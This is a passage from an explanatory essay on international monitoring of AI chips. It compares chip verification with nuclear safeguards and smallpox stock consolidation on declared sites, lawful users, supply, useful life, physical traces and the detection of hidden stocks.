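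The vials had gone unnoticed for about sixty years, throughout the effort to reduce the number of laboratories holding smallpox. The United States had helped lead that effort and had no reason to hide six vials when it openly held hundreds of samples in Atlanta. A chip register that relied on owners' reports would miss some equipment in the same way, for example when a company closed and left servers in storage. Production records, which the WHO never had for smallpox samples, would help find the missing chips.

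### How far the comparisons apply to chips

In both cases, having a limited number of declared sites made regular inspection affordable. It did not reveal undeclared stocks or ensure that declared holders kept their promises. Chips differ from uranium and smallpox in several ways, some of which would make monitoring easier.

| | Nuclear material | Smallpox virus | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared sites | 1,367 in 2023 | 2 | None under a treaty yet |
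| Lawful users | Power companies, research centers and others | Two approved laboratories | Companies, universities and governments |
| New supply | Mines, enrichment plants and reactors | Grows from a tiny sample | Millions a year from a few factories |
| Useful life | Decades to thousands of years | At least 60 years in cold storage | A few years for frontier training |
| Physical traces | Radiation and particles | Genetic material | Heat and power use while running |

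The clearest difference between chips and smallpox is that someone who steals one vial of the virus can grow more. A laboratory may not need the vial, since in 2018 Canadian researchers described assembling horsepox, a related virus, from DNA they had ordered by mail. Someone who steals eight chips can't use them to grow more, so a chip monitor can tolerate small losses that would be unacceptable with smallpox. It has to be stricter about what the chips produce, because a trained model is as easy to copy as any other file.

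Nuclear safeguards also tolerate small losses, and the draft agreement's limit of 16 H100s serves a similar purpose to the IAEA's significant quantity. But negotiators would have to keep revising the chip limit because the number of chips needed for a dangerous model is falling, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has changed little in decades.

Radiation gives nuclear inspectors evidence that chips don't provide. In 2023 inspectors used 1,056 systems that measure nuclear material without damaging it, and collected 600 samples to look for traces of undeclared nuclear work. A swab can pick up uranium particles long after the equipment is gone. If somebody removes the chips from a room, inspectors may find racks and heavy electrical wiring, but nothing that proves what the chips computed.

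Uranium also differs physically according to its use. Fuel for most power reactors contains under 5 percent uranium-235, a share inspectors can measure, and a state would have to enrich it much further to make a weapon. An AI chip is physically the same whether its work is permitted or forbidden, so confirming that it is still in its rack is much less reassuring than confirming that reactor fuel is still in its storage pond.

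Chips would be harder to gather than smallpox samples because cloud companies earn money from every chip they run, whereas most laboratories lost very little by giving up the virus. Nuclear power is a better comparison, because inspectors have learned to work in commercial plants without shutting them down. But reactor owners don't usually replace all their fuel with a much more powerful kind every few years, as chip owners might.

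One benefit of rapid replacement is that a hidden stock of chips falls behind new ones within a few years, whereas plutonium stored for a generation can still be used in a weapon. Better training methods can partly make up for older chips, but a government that wanted its secret cluster to keep up with the frontier would still have to keep buying new ones, and every purchase would give investigators another chance to find the cluster.
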